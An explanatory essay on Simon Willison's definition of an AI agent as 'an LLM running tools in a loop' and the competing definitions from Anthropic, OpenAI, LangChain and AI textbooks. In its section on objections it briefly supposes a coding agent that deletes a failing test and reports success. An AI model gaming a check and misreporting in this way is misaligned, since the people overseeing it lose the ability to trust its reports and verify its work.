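# Simon Willison's definition of an AI agent as a language model running tools in a loop

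## How Willison came to define the word "agent"

An AI agent is, loosely, a program that uses artificial intelligence to carry out a task for someone, usually in several steps. Researchers and companies have never agreed on a much more precise definition.

Simon Willison is an independent programmer who created the data tool Datasette and co-created the web framework Django. He has blogged about web development since 2002, according to a conference biography, AI Engineer's *Simon Willison*. After avoiding the word "agent" for about two years, he settled on a definition on 18 September 2025 in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." He credited Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with having already settled on "tools in a loop".

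### Models, tools and harnesses

A large language model (LLM) continues text. In *How coding agents work*, Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly continue with "mat". In a chatbot, software lays out the conversation as a kind of script, and the model continues it by writing the next turn. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the software has to resend the whole conversation every time.

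An LLM by itself can only produce text, so it cannot look up today's weather or open a file. To do those things, it needs a tool, which is an ordinary function in a computer program, and a harness, which is the software around the model that makes the tool available and runs the tool. A tool call is the model's request that the harness run a particular tool with particular inputs.

Willison's guide uses a weather question as an example. The harness first tells the model that, to find out the weather, it should end its turn with a specially marked request naming the weather function and a city. When a user asks about San Francisco, the model writes this request, or tool call, with "San Francisco" filled in, and stops. The harness finds the request in the text, runs the function, adds the result (61 degrees, partly cloudy) to the conversation and calls the model again. The model can now answer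 because the temperature is in the text it is continuing. The loop is the harness repeating this process each time the model writes another tool call instead of an answer.

Willison built a program that ran a language model with tools in a loop long before he accepted the word "agent" for it. In March 2023, he published *A simple Python implementation of the ReAct pattern for LLMs*, with a few dozen lines of code that let OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo search Wikipedia, search his blog and use a calculator. When asked what England shares borders with, the model requested a Wikipedia search, received a snippet about England and answered Wales and Scotland. The loop ended when the model requested no further action or after five turns. Willison named the program after ReAct (short for "reason and act"), a pattern from a research paper, and did not call it an agent.

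### A dispute from the 1990s

People were arguing over the word long before LLMs. At a workshop on distributed AI, the computer scientist Carl Hewitt remarked that the question "what is an agent?" is embarrassing for people who work on agents in just the way that "what is intelligence?" is embarrassing for the rest of AI. Michael Wooldridge reported the remark in *What is an Agent?*, a draft from November 1994 that was later published in a journal as *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995). Wooldridge and Jennings thought the term was hard to define because many people in neighbouring fields used it and no single definition could satisfy them all.

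They were unsure whether this mattered. They accepted that a disagreement over terminology may be harmless if people are building useful things, but they also feared that "agent" might become a "noise" term, open to abuse and misuse. The word was already attracting commercial interest, and they cited a forecast by the consultancy Ovum that the agent industry would be worth some $3.5 billion by 2000.

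They responded by describing two usages without choosing between them. In the weak sense, an agent is a system that works without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents, responds to its surroundings and takes initiative toward goals. In the strong sense, favoured by some AI researchers, its designers also describe or build it in mental terms such as belief and intention. One of their examples of the weak kind is the "softbot", a program that issues Unix commands and interprets the results. A coding agent today does something close to this, except that an LLM chooses the commands.

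Willison (2024) posted the passage on his blog on 12 October 2024, including the concession that the disagreement might be harmless. When he quoted it again in September 2025, he stopped before the concession and added that the term makes a conversation less clear without a shared definition. The two positions are compatible, because a programmer can build a working tool loop without caring what it is called, as Willison had in 2023, and still have trouble discussing "agents" with a stranger.

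### The 2024 crowd-sourcing

Five days before he posted that passage, on 7 October 2024, Willison asked Twitter for a robust definition of "agent", as applied to AI and LLMs, that would fit in a 280-character tweet. He also asked readers to like the answers that made sense to them. He later published the raw results in *agents.md* under his username (simonw, 2024). Willison gives the total as 211 definitions. The file holds 211 posts, but four are his own, and a fair number of the others don't define anything. One consists only of another user's name. Another reads "something like" and breaks off, presumably because the collected data left out an image. One contributor credited the answer to ChatGPT.

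In December 2024 Willison gave the whole file to an experimental version of Google's Gemini model and told it to group the posts to illustrate the "different shapes of definition". Gemini produced 13 groups. The table uses shortened labels and shows the nine groups that contain something like a definition.

| Gemini's group | Replies quoted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, goal-oriented systems | 8 | Software that can "autonomously learn, adapt, and act in pursuit of its assigned goal" |
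| LLMs that use tools | 9 | "An LLM that can use several tools to achieve a multi step task" |
| LLM-driven control flow | 5 | "an agent is LLM-based control flow" |
| Long-running processes | 4 | A program that checks flight prices from time to time and books when they are good |
| Acting on a user's behalf | 4 | "Takes action on your behalf" |
| Multi-step tasks | 4 | A system that completes complex tasks with "little to no human intervention" |
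| Metaphor and abstraction | 7 | "control system for future states" |
| Business and non-technical | 4 | A "digital butler who never needs a coffee break" |
| Comparison with other concepts | 3 | "The LLM equivalent of 'functions'" |

The other four groups are jokes, vague answers, doubts that any definition exists, and specific implementations. Gemini gave no examples of the vague answers or the implementations. It quoted only 56 posts across all 13 groups, so its output doesn't show where it would have put the remaining three-quarters.

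Gemini also sorted some of the definitions oddly. It put "LLM calls in a for loop" and "While loop around LLM call" under humour, next to a joke about impressing venture capitalists. Less than a year later, Willison seriously adopted a very similar definition.

The number 13 is weak evidence of how many meanings were in circulation, because Willison had asked for different shapes and a model given that instruction will find some. Many of the replies overlap heavily, and one contributor thought the vast majority described the same thing, an LLM with tools, memory and data that performs a task autonomously. The contributors were also a narrow group of people who followed Willison or saw the request through its 71 reposts. The replies are good evidence that technically minded people described agents in many different ways in late 2024, but they cannot show how common each description was.

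The likes are no better a guide. Twenty-three minutes after his request, Willison complained of "very few votes". The most popular reply, with 175 likes, came from Dan Jeffries, who described a system that can complete "long running, open ended tasks in the real world". Harrison Chase, co-founder of the software company LangChain, came second with 158. In his answer, an application is more agentic the more an LLM decides its control flow, the order in which its steps run. Neither reply mentions a tool or a loop. Both also went up seven minutes after the request, so they had much longer to collect likes than answers that arrived in the evening, which often got none.

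In a third reply, the writer known as swyx offered "agent = llm + memory + planning + tools + while loop". Willison's file lists it with ten reposts, more than 14,000 views and zero likes. The zero looks like missing data, so the reply may have received more likes than the file shows.

None of the popular answers matches the wording Willison adopted in September 2025. The closest match is his own post, which he wrote about eleven hours after the request and which got 17 likes. In it, he said he tested every proposed definition by asking whether it covered ChatGPT Code Interpreter, a feature that lets ChatGPT write and run Python code. He described that feature as an LLM with tools, "running in a loop" and "trying to achieve a goal", and asked whether this was "agentic" enough. He had therefore written almost the whole definition eleven months before he adopted it, but as a description of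 a test case.

### From complaint to adoption

In 2024, Willison lacked confidence that anyone else meant the same thing by "agent". His blog entries show this quite clearly when read in order, and he gathered most of them on one page, *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”*.

On 20 December 2024, Willison recommended *Building effective agents*, an Anthropic article by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang. The article distinguishes workflows, in which a programmer fixes the path in code, from agents, in which LLMs "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". It adds that agents are typically just LLMs using tools in a loop, with feedback from the environment. Willison called this account "a definition I can live with". He wrote that his main complaint about the term was that people who used it seemed to assume everyone shared their definition, and he praised Schluntz and Zhang for stating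 theirs at the start.

Eleven days later, Willison (2024) complained about the term again in his year-end review, *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*. He called it "extremely frustrating" and wrote that someone who claims to be building agents has told him almost nothing. He saw two main camps and did not yet side with either. One thought of agents as things that act on a person's behalf, like a travel agent. The other thought of them as LLMs with tools that they can run in a loop to solve a problem.

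Others shared Willison's confusion. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted the technology site TechCrunch's verdict that "no one knows what the hell an AI agent is".

Willison (2025) attended an Anthropic developer conference on 22 May 2025 and was irritated that every talk used the word "agent" dozens of times without offering a useful definition. Then, in a workshop, Hannah Moran of Anthropic defined agents as "models using tools in a loop". Willison wrote that he could live with that and was glad someone had said it aloud. Five days later the French company Mistral announced a product for building agents, which it described as autonomous systems that plan, use tools and take actions. Willison translated this for his readers as a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) plus a bundle of tools running in a loop.

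On 5 June Solomon Hykes, the creator of the software tool Docker, gave a ruder version on a conference slide, defining an agent as "an LLM wrecking its environment in a loop". The accompanying diagram shows the model acting on the environment and receiving feedback, with a separate arrow leading to "Stop". Willison (2025) thought this was the best definition he had seen because it combined the tool loop with an older academic idea of an agent as something that acts in an environment. Later that month he praised Anthropic again, for clearly stating at the start of an article on its research system that agents are LLMs "autonomously using tools in a loop".

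Even so, he was reluctant to use the word "agent" on its own. In a June post on security, he wrote about LLM systems that use tools and said readers could call them "AI agents" if they liked. On 6 August he welcomed Google's phrase "asynchronous coding agent" for its product Jules, but explained that he still avoided "agent" alone as "infuriatingly vague". Both entries appear in a second collection, Willison's *54 posts tagged “definitions”*.

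Six weeks later Willison changed his mind. He wrote that over the previous few weeks he had noticed himself using the word in conversation without having to define it, roll his eyes or add scare quotes. He settled on a definition because, he argued, jargon is useful only when the speaker can be confident that listeners share its meaning. Otherwise people can spend their time passionately discussing different things. By that standard, a definition has to be widely held as well as clear. This would explain why he found Anthropic's account acceptable in December 2024 but kept avoiding the word until the following September.

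He gave fairly thin evidence that people had come to agree on the meaning. He cited his own recent conversations, Anthropic's usage, and the many companies that had built the pattern into their model APIs, but he ran no second poll. He was careful about the claim, though. The title includes both "I think" and "may", and he limited the agreement to people who build software with LLMs. He still expected anyone else to use the word for travel agents, replacement employees or some loose idea of autonomy, and recommended asking them what they meant.

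Three months later, in his review of 2025, Willison gave a slightly different account. He wrote that by September he had become fed up with avoiding the term because it lacked a clear definition, and had decided to treat agents as LLMs that run tools in a loop to achieve a goal. This "unblocked" him for productive conversations. The two accounts are compatible, but in September he had also made a claim about how other people use the word, saying that engineers had converged on a meaning and he was following them.

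## What the tool-loop definition says and who uses it

A programmer can tell whether a program meets Willison's definition by reading its source code. The code must contain a call to a language model, functions the model can call, a loop that sends the functions' results back to the model, and a condition that ends the loop. Each requirement excludes programs that people might otherwise call agents.

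The word "LLM" in Willison's definition excludes chess engines and self-driving cars. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, count both as another kind of AI agent because they also act, observe the outcome and act again. Willison dropped the word in March 2026, and his definition in *What is agentic engineering?* reads "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". This changes little because he offers the sentence as a definition for the field of LLMs and then explains that an agent is software that calls an LLM. He kept "LLM" in a workshop handout, *Coding agents*.

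In Willison's explanation, the agent is the software, or harness, that calls the model and runs the tools it requests. Michael Bolin of OpenAI likewise treats "agent" and "harness" as the same thing in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). Anthropic's wording, "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", makes the model the agent, while LangChain's *Agents* includes both in its equation "Agent = Model + Harness". The difference rarely causes trouble, but it affects how agents are counted. One model in two harnesses is two agents under Willison's definition and arguably one under Anthropic's.

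Willison's definition excludes a plain chatbot because it requires tools. In *You Should Write An Agent*, a tutorial for the hosting company Fly.io, Thomas Ptacek writes 15 lines of code that hold a conversation with a model, then notes that an "According To Simon" agent also needs tools. Almost anything can be a tool, including a calculator, a web browser or a whole programming language. In *How to Build an Agent*, Ball (2025) also requires that the tools let the model modify something outside its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. This stricter definition would exclude a program that only searches and reads, which Willison's would include.

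The loop requirement excludes programs in which the model requests a function once and never receives the result, such as a voice assistant that turns a sentence into a command to switch on the lights. Willison explains that "to achieve a goal" means the loop has a stopping condition. On that reading, a program that has a model check an inbox every minute forever is not an agent.

### The loop in code

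In pseudocode, the whole mechanism takes about eight lines:

```
conversation = [instructions, goal]
repeat up to LIMIT times:
    reply = model(conversation, tools)
    add reply to conversation
    if reply requests no tool: return reply
    result = run(reply.tool, reply.inputs)
    add result to conversation
return "step limit reached"
```

The harness does everything in the loop except produce the model's replies. It ends the loop when a reply contains no tool calls or when the loop reaches its iteration limit.

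A working version is not much longer. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes Ark, a small coding agent for teaching and research whose loop takes 18 lines. Ark also requires the model to request a special "finish" action and supply its proposed code changes. The harness checks the changes, and the loop can continue if they are not acceptable.

The other parts of Ark are much larger. The full program has 1,471 lines, including 346 in the largest file, which repairs and applies the model's edits. Even the standing instructions to the model take up 33 lines. Valente first tried two open-weight Qwen models, which had trouble following the required response format and producing usable edits. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, Ark solved eight of ten small maintenance tasks. Ark met the tool-loop definition with all three models, so a buyer can't use the definition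 to judge how well an agent works.

### Repairing a failing test

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a shop's software. The test expects a 10% discount to reduce a price of 100 to 90. The model's first input contains the instructions, the tool descriptions and the request, and is 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word). Each step adds 500 tokens.

| Model call | Input tokens | Model's reply | What the harness does |
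|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | Asks to run the tests | Runs them and adds the failure: expected 90, got 110 |
| 2 | 1,500 | Asks to read the pricing file | Adds the file's text |
| 3 | 2,000 | Asks to change a plus sign to a minus | Edits the file and adds a confirmation |
| 4 | 2,500 | Asks to run the tests again | Runs them and adds the report that all pass |
| 5 | 3,000 | Explains the repair and asks for no tool | Shows the explanation and ends the loop |

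The run takes five model calls and four tool calls, in an order that the programmer who wrote the harness did not specify. The model generated a call to read the pricing file because the failure report was already part of the text it was continuing, and it could correct the sign because the file's contents were then in that text too.

Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, recommends agents for problems that have a clear criterion for success and need some tedious trial and error. His examples include speeding up a slow database query and shrinking an oversized software container. A good set of automated tests helps with all such problems because it gives the model reliable feedback.

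The harness sends the whole history with every call, so the five inputs total 10,000 tokens, although the conversation is 3,000 tokens long by the last call. For *n* calls, with a first input of *a* tokens and *d* more tokens at each step, the total is *na* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2. Fifty calls with the same starting size and growth would total 662,500 tokens, about 66 times as many for ten times the calls.

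Bolin confirms that the amount of data Codex sends grows quadratically in this way. Most of the computation does not have to, because a provider can reuse its earlier work when a new input begins with exactly the same tokens as a recent one. In the example, 7,000 of the 10,000 tokens are repeats that the provider could process with little computation. An early version of Codex's support for external tools prevented this reuse by listing the tools in an inconsistent order. When the working directory changes mid-conversation, Codex now adds a new message instead of editing the old one, so the earlier tokens stay the same.

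Agents are still more expensive than chat. In June 2025, Willison quoted figures from Anthropic in which agents typically used about four times as many tokens as chat interactions, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many.

### What Willison left out

Willison considered writing "a goal set by a user" but decided against it because an agent's goal can come from another model. In Anthropic's research feature, for example, a lead agent breaks a question into parts and creates three to five sub-agents to search in parallel. It gives each one an objective, an answer format and guidance on which tools to use, and each then runs its own loop. The words "set by a user" would exclude the sub-agents from the definition but not the lead agent, although they work in the same way.

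He also left out memory, which some people think an agent must have. He replied that the loop already includes a basic form of it, because the conversation holds the earlier steps. For longer-term memory, he suggested adding more tools. Ark, which has no such tools, starts every run with an empty memory. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents that write notes to a file and read them back later. An agent playing Pokémon used such notes to keep count of its training over thousands of steps, and carried on after its context had been cleared.

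The conversation is an imperfect short-term memory in long runs. Before it outgrows the context window, many harnesses replace it with a summary, a step known as compaction. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can discard details that only later prove important. Two programs with the same eight-line loop can therefore retain very different information after an hour's work. This is a good reason to ask about an agent's memory, but it doesn't seem a reason to put memory in the definition, since a program that loses information is still running tools in a loop.

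### ChatGPT Code Interpreter as a test case

Code Interpreter, which Willison had used to test definitions in 2024, is a useful borderline case because it meets every part of his definition but doesn't look much like a digital worker. In an ordinary chat, the model writes Python, the harness runs it in a sealed-off container, and the model reads the result or error message and tries again.

Under the tool-loop definition, ChatGPT with Code Interpreter is plainly an agent, because it doesn't matter how much of the world the tools can reach. Other definitions are less clear about this case. On the forum Hacker News, a user called bhouston defined an agent as something that affects the world, senses the effect and chooses further actions without a human in between. When Willison asked whether ChatGPT with Code Interpreter was an agent, the reply was that it was "a bit of a grey area", because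 the feedback loop was there but was "a little self-contained".

Willison's own usage did not match the definition at first. Twelve days after he adopted it, in *Designing agentic loops*, he mentioned Code Interpreter among "agent-like tools". In the later workshop handout, he treated ChatGPT and Claude as coding agents when they use their code interpreters.

### Objections

If Code Interpreter is an agent, so is a chatbot that runs a few web searches before recommending a restaurant. Many people would find this too broad, but anyone who adopts the definition has to accept it. The word "agent" then describes how a program is running, so the same chatbot is no longer an agent when its tools are switched off, and the word can't separate a special class of products from ordinary chatbots.

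Willison accepts this because, when a developer claims to be building an agent, he assumes only that they are connecting tools to an LLM in a bounded loop. In May 2026 he posted Boris Mann's remark that the phrase "11 AI agents" is meaningless, much like saying you have 11 spreadsheets or browser tabs. People who want "agent" to mean a capable or independent system need a different definition.

Another complaint is that the definition leaves out the beliefs and intentions that some AI researchers of the 1990s expected an agent to have. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) compares LLM agents with that tradition and finds that they can react to their surroundings, but that many current systems might be better described as sophisticated distributed LLM applications than as true multi-agent systems. LLM agents can also do badly when a task depends on understanding what other agents believe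 or intend.

This objection fails against Willison, who makes no claim about minds. In the post where he adopted the definition, he wrote that humans can form their own goals and intentions and that AI agents "can do nothing of the sort". The weak sense of "agent" that Wooldridge and Jennings described didn't require beliefs or intentions either. Leaving them out also has a practical advantage, because a programmer can check source code for a loop much more easily than for a belief. The objection does work against anyone who argues that a system must have intentions of its own because it runs tools in a loop.

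A more damaging problem is that a loop can stop before the agent has achieved anything. Common programming toolkits show several ways this happens:

- The model may stop asking for tools because it has a question for the user, as Bolin notes of Codex.
- AI SDK's *Loop Control* describes a default limit of 20 steps, whether or not the task is finished.
- LangChain sets a much higher limit of 9,999 steps and advises developers to lower it for agents in real use.
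- Strands Agents' *Agent Loop* lists cancellation from outside and a reply cut off at the token limit among the reasons for stopping.

The model can also be wrong about whether it has finished. If the agent in the worked example had deleted the failing test and reported success, the harness would have ended the loop the same way.

A goal doesn't guarantee that the loop will stop, either. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) examines agents that keep calling models and tools indefinitely, and attributes this to the lack of an effective bound on the path that feeds results back. These programs have goals, and programmers would ordinarily call them broken agents, but Willison's explanation of "goal" seems to imply that they are not agents at all.

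The objection holds against his explanation, in which he treats having a goal and having a stopping condition as the same thing, and against his March 2026 chapter, where a coding agent runs code in a loop "until that goal has been met". It doesn't refute the one-sentence definition, because people do plenty of things to achieve goals they never reach. One version of LangChain's documentation handles this well by quoting Willison's sentence and adding that an agent runs until the model gives a final output or the loop reaches an iteration limit.

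The last objection is to the word "a" in "a loop". Ross (2026), in *The Agentic Loop*, argues that developers are building three loops. The outer one calls the model repeatedly. The second, inside the first, works through the tool calls when the model has requested several at once. In the third, a person decides whether to approve each call. Ross concedes that the third isn't really a loop in the program, which just waits for an answer.

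This loop can also run inside larger loops. A conversation with Codex repeats the whole process each time the user sends a message. In April 2026 OpenAI added a /goal command, which Willison described as keeping Codex going until it evaluates the goal as complete or uses up its token budget.

None of this refutes the definition, because a program with three nested loops still contains the loop that matters, which sends tool results back to the model. But Ross's account is a better guide for building an agent because it shows where a person can intervene. In the eight lines above, a harness that asks for approval would do so just before running the tool.

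### Who uses the definition

The best evidence that the idea is widely shared comes from people who described it before Willison adopted it, since they can't have taken it from him. Willison's post reproduces a meme that Josh Bickett tweeted in November 2023, in which the simpleton and the sage both define an agent as "An LLM in a loop with an objective". Anthropic was writing about LLMs that use tools in a loop by December 2024. In April 2025 Ball told readers that there was no secret behind a code-editing agent, only "an LLM, a loop, and enough tokens". Bickett's and Ball's phrases don't mention tools, and Ball's doesn't mention a goal either. But Ball's full definition requires tools, and his tutorial describes the same exchange of tool requests and results.

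Anthropic repeated its definition in September 2025 in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* and reported that, while working with customers, it saw "the field converging on this simple paradigm". This is useful evidence because Anthropic sees many agents, although its customers may well have learned the phrase from Anthropic.

Several later sources agree without crediting Willison at the point where they define the word:

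- AI SDK's *Agents* defines agents as LLMs that use tools in a loop to accomplish tasks, and the toolkit's main class for building them has the name ToolLoopAgent.
- Bolin writes that an agent loop is "at the heart of every AI agent". This is notable because OpenAI's public statements usually define agents by their independence.
- Reid and colleagues, in their August 2026 report for an Australian government department, make the loop the test. For their purposes, a system that does not plan, act, observe the outcome and repeat is not an AI agent.

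The Australian report is probably the most valuable of these, because it discusses governance for an audience that includes policymakers and uses the loop to rule out systems as agents. Bolin's sentence is weaker support for the definition, because it implies that every agent has a loop but not that everything with such a loop is an agent.

Other sources took the definition directly from Willison. LangChain's documentation links to his post, and Ptacek names him. In spring 2026, a University of Washington computer science course used Willison's chapter as a reading. These cases show that his wording is spreading and that some teachers and toolmakers find it useful, but they shouldn't count as further independent agreement because they all repeat him.

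Tutorials and glossaries are weaker evidence. Real Python's *Build an AI Agent From Scratch in Python*, updated in November 2026, teaches readers to build an agent as an "agentic loop" in about 90 lines of code. Tutorial writers have good reason to choose the simplest design that works, whatever they think "agent" should mean. Ricciuti (2026), in *A complete Agentic Engineering glossary*, defines an agent as a program that invokes an LLM in a loop and "has agency over certain operations", which explains "agent" in terms of agency.

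These sources support Willison's limited claim from September 2025 that people who build software with LLMs now have a shared meaning of "agent" they can rely on. They are individual examples rather than a survey, so they can't show what proportion of developers use that meaning. Nearly all come from people who write or teach code, so they offer little evidence of what managers or customers mean by the word.

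## The competing definitions and the case for each

Companies that sell agents to people who don't write software tend to describe what an agent does for its user and leave out how it works. OpenAI is the most prominent example, and its definition is the main alternative to "tools in a loop".

### Agents as independent workers

On 23 January 2025 OpenAI launched Operator, which used its own web browser to fill in forms and order groceries. Willison recorded that in the launch video OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defined agents as AI systems that "can do work for you independently". OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) uses almost the same wording and adds "you give it a task and it will execute it". The press pack for OpenAI's developer conference that October defined an agent as a system that "can do work independently on behalf of the user". Willison (2025) added this to his collection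 of definitions and complained that OpenAI continued to "muddy the waters".

In the same month, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that people should think of an agent as "almost like an employee or an intern". He attributed this idea to the AI labs and "maybe" to himself. He said existing systems fell short of it, partly because they could not keep learning from what people told them. Yet a minute earlier he had called Claude and Codex "very early agents" that he used every day, so he also applied the word to systems that did not yet meet that standard.

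The idea is much older than LLMs. In a 1984 interview that Willison also collected, Steve Jobs predicted that computers would become "agents", as if there were "a little person inside that box" who anticipated what the user wanted.

The case for this definition is that users care about what gets done. OpenAI's accounting team, for example, has an agent that prepares journal entries and reconciles balance sheets at the end of each month. The accountants need to know whether the figures are right and how carefully to check them, and they can't learn either from the fact that the agent runs tools in a loop. The definition would also still apply if engineers replaced the tool loop with something better, because an agent that did the same work would still be an agent.

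Willison's first objection is that the definition is vague. He doubted that large companies with an "agent strategy" could clearly say what an agent is. Chase (2025), in *How to think about agent frameworks*, made the same complaint about a similar sentence in OpenAI's guide to building agents, calling it "not practical at all".

The criticism of defining agents by their independence has merit. A spam filter is an AI system that works for its user all day without supervision, but hardly anyone calls it an agent. Operator, one of OpenAI's first "independent" agents, was meant to ask for approval before it placed an order or sent an email. It handed control back to the user for logins and payment details, and it required close supervision on email and financial sites. OpenAI had good safety reasons for these limits, but they made Operator depend on a person at many of the most important steps.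 The definition doesn't specify how much human help a system can need and still count as independent.

A defender could reply that independence is easy to define precisely for a particular job. For example, "prepares the month-end accounts and needs one review" is clear, and more useful to an accountant than "runs tools in a loop". This seems right, but the precision comes from the added details. So the objection applies to OpenAI's one-sentence definition, but not to describing agents by how independently they work.

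### Whether accountability belongs in the definition

Willison also objects to a stronger version of the idea, in which agents replace human staff. He called this his least favourite definition and, in September 2025, dismissed such agents as science fiction. He argued that only people can be accountable, by which he meant taking responsibility for their actions and learning from their mistakes. He wrote that putting an AI agent on a performance improvement plan "makes no sense at all". He also quoted a 1979 IBM training slide, according to which a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision.

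The slide's conclusion is a rule about how people should use computers, and such a rule is only needed if a computer could make the decision. An agent could meet Altman's definition by preparing a company's accounts with nobody watching, while the finance director remained responsible for the accounts. Accountability is therefore a reason to limit what agents decide, or to name a person who is responsible for them, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has defined "agent" badly.

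The objection is stronger against the word "replacement". Part of an employee's role is to answer for the work. If the definition includes that responsibility, no software can meet it, however capable it becomes. A company that removes the employee still has to make somebody else responsible.

Learning from mistakes is a separate matter because engineers can improve it. Karpathy listed continual learning among the missing abilities in October 2025. Six months later, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) described agents that have memory, accept corrections in conversation and "get better as teams use them". That may be much less than Karpathy had in mind, but it shows that this half of Willison's argument depends on the state of the technology. The "science fiction" claim does too, since it is about what exists, and a definition can be clear before anything meets it.

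### OpenAI's two ways of describing its products

Willison called OpenAI the biggest source of confusion he knew of about the word "agent". In March 2025 the company released its Agents SDK, a library for programmers, which he thought was much closer to the tool-loop idea than Altman's wording. In July it moved Operator's abilities into ChatGPT as "ChatGPT agent", which Willison described as a browser automation system.

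These products fit different definitions, though the definitions overlap. A programmer could use the SDK to build an agent whose only tool converts currencies, but that agent would not resemble an employee. ChatGPT agent is closer to Altman's description because a user can give it an errand. It also fits the tool-loop definition because the model receives a screenshot of a web page, requests a click or some typing, and then receives a screenshot of the result.

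OpenAI still used both kinds of description in 2026. In April it told customers that workspace agents could take on many of the tasks "people already do at work" and keep working while their users were away. OpenAI's *Scale your team with workspace agents* describes them as taking on "entire workflows on their own". OpenAI's developer documentation describes agents that plan and complete tasks using tools, and recommends the SDK to anyone who wants to control "the agent loop".

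Both descriptions can apply to the same software. Codex powers the workspace agents, and Bolin had explained in January that Codex runs a tool loop. Chase wrote in 2025 that, despite the "grandiose" definition that opens OpenAI's guide, the company basically meant an LLM using tools in a loop. That is probably true of the products OpenAI sells as agents, but the definitions still cover different things. The spam filter meets only OpenAI's definition, and if a person has to supervise every step, the currency converter meets only Willison's.

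### Agents as programs that a model steers

Chase's own definition of an agent, in the LangChain blog post *What is an agent?*, is a system that "uses an LLM to decide the control flow ...", meaning that the LLM decides the program's next step. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, quote a nearly identical definition from Hugging Face, the AI company where they work: "programs where LLM outputs control the workflow".

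A company might use a model to handle customers' emails. If the model only summarises each email for the staff, it controls nothing. If it chooses between a refund procedure and a technical one, it controls one branch of the program, and Chase would call the system a router. If it can also look up an order, ask the customer a question and decide when the case is finished, it controls most of the path. Systems that build new tools and remember them for later are at the far end of Chase's scale. Voyager, a research system, did this with skills in the game Minecraft.

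The argument for this definition is that agency comes in degrees. Chase took the point from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who suggested that people accept this and stop arguing over which systems are true agents. The more the model decides, the harder the program is to predict, so engineers need to test its intermediate steps more and build in ways to recover from errors halfway through and for a person to step in. LangChain sells software for these purposes and benefits if developers think this way, but the reasoning doesn't depend on whose software they buy.

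LangChain still used the definition in July 2026. Ou (2026), in *What is an AI agent?*, describes six levels of autonomy, based on whether the code or the model decides the output of each step, which step comes next and which steps are available. Ou compares them to the numbered levels for self-driving cars, which let engineers discuss a car's abilities without arguing over whether it "really" drives itself. The car industry agreed on its levels, but Ou concedes that the AI industry hasn't agreed on any.

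Chase himself pointed out the main weakness of his definition, that the email router meets it. A single choice between two procedures is far from what most people imagine when they hear "agent". By 2025 his answer was that he hated talking about whether something is an agent and preferred to talk about how agentic it is. This works well for designing a system, but it doesn't help anyone who needs a yes or no. Ou draws a line at the point where the model chooses the next step, but the router meets that test too.

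Anthropic's definition is stricter. Its 2024 article uses "workflow" for a system whose path is fixed in code, and it lists routing as one of five workflow patterns. In another, one model writes something and a second reviews it, and they repeat this until the work passes review. This system has LLMs, a loop, a goal and a stopping condition, but Anthropic classes it as a workflow, not an agent, because a programmer fixed the order of the steps. It wouldn't meet Willison's definition either unless the models also had tools. Anthropic distinguishes workflows from agents but calls both "agentic systems", an approach Chase said he loved.

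The distinction between workflows and agents also matters in a dispute about engineering. Latent Space's *In the Matter of OpenAI vs LangGraph* describes the 2025 argument over OpenAI's guide as a contest between people who want a big model to "take the wheel" and people who want to write code, which is the approach LangChain's LangGraph framework supports. Chase thought nearly all the systems his company saw in real use combined workflows and agents. If so, "agent" often describes one part of a product better than the whole. He expected a simple tool loop to be enough mainly when someone had trained the model for that kind of task, as OpenAI had for Deep Research.

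Chase's and Willison's definitions are largely compatible. In a tool loop, the model chooses which tool runs next and usually when to stop, so the program is already well along Chase's scale. Ou calls the loop "the mechanism by which the model ends up owning control flow". This is how LangChain can quote Willison's sentence in its documentation while keeping its own definition. The two definitions differ at the bottom of the scale, where Chase considers a router slightly agentic and Willison doesn't consider it an agent.

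### Agents as anything that acts in an environment

All the definitions that mention an LLM exclude most of the agents that AI researchers studied before about 2020. The standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, has a much broader definition. Its 1995 edition, as Mitchell and colleagues quote it, applies the word to anything that "can be viewed as perceiving its environment" with sensors and acting on it with effectors. The definition in the 2020 edition is almost the same, but replaces "effectors" with "actuators". In another textbook, David Poole and Alan Mackworth define an agent as something that "acts in an environment" and give worms, thermostats, humans, companies and countries as examples.

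This definition has the advantage of not depending on any particular technology. It covers a chess program, a self-driving car and a coding agent, so a researcher can ask of all three what the system can perceive, what it can change and how well its actions serve its goal. A definition that begins with "LLM" would need rewriting if agents came to use another kind of model.

The obvious complaint is that a definition that includes thermostats and countries excludes very little. The programmer Gareth Andrew, in another post called *What is an agent?*, points out that even a simple chatbot qualifies. Its environment is the person it talks to, its action is a reply and its feedback is whatever the person types next. Andrew thinks the definition isn't much help unless someone wants a catch-all term. He adds that Russell and Norvig did want one, because they were defining the whole field of AI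 as the study of agents. They also described a narrower class, goal-directed agents, which receive a goal rather than a procedure to follow.

That answers the complaint as far as the textbooks are concerned, but the definition still doesn't help a buyer compare two products, since both will meet it. Andrew does draw a good practical lesson from it, that an agent's usefulness depends on its environment. The same model in the same loop can do very different things with a calculator than with a company's whole code repository, and "tools in a loop" doesn't distinguish the two.

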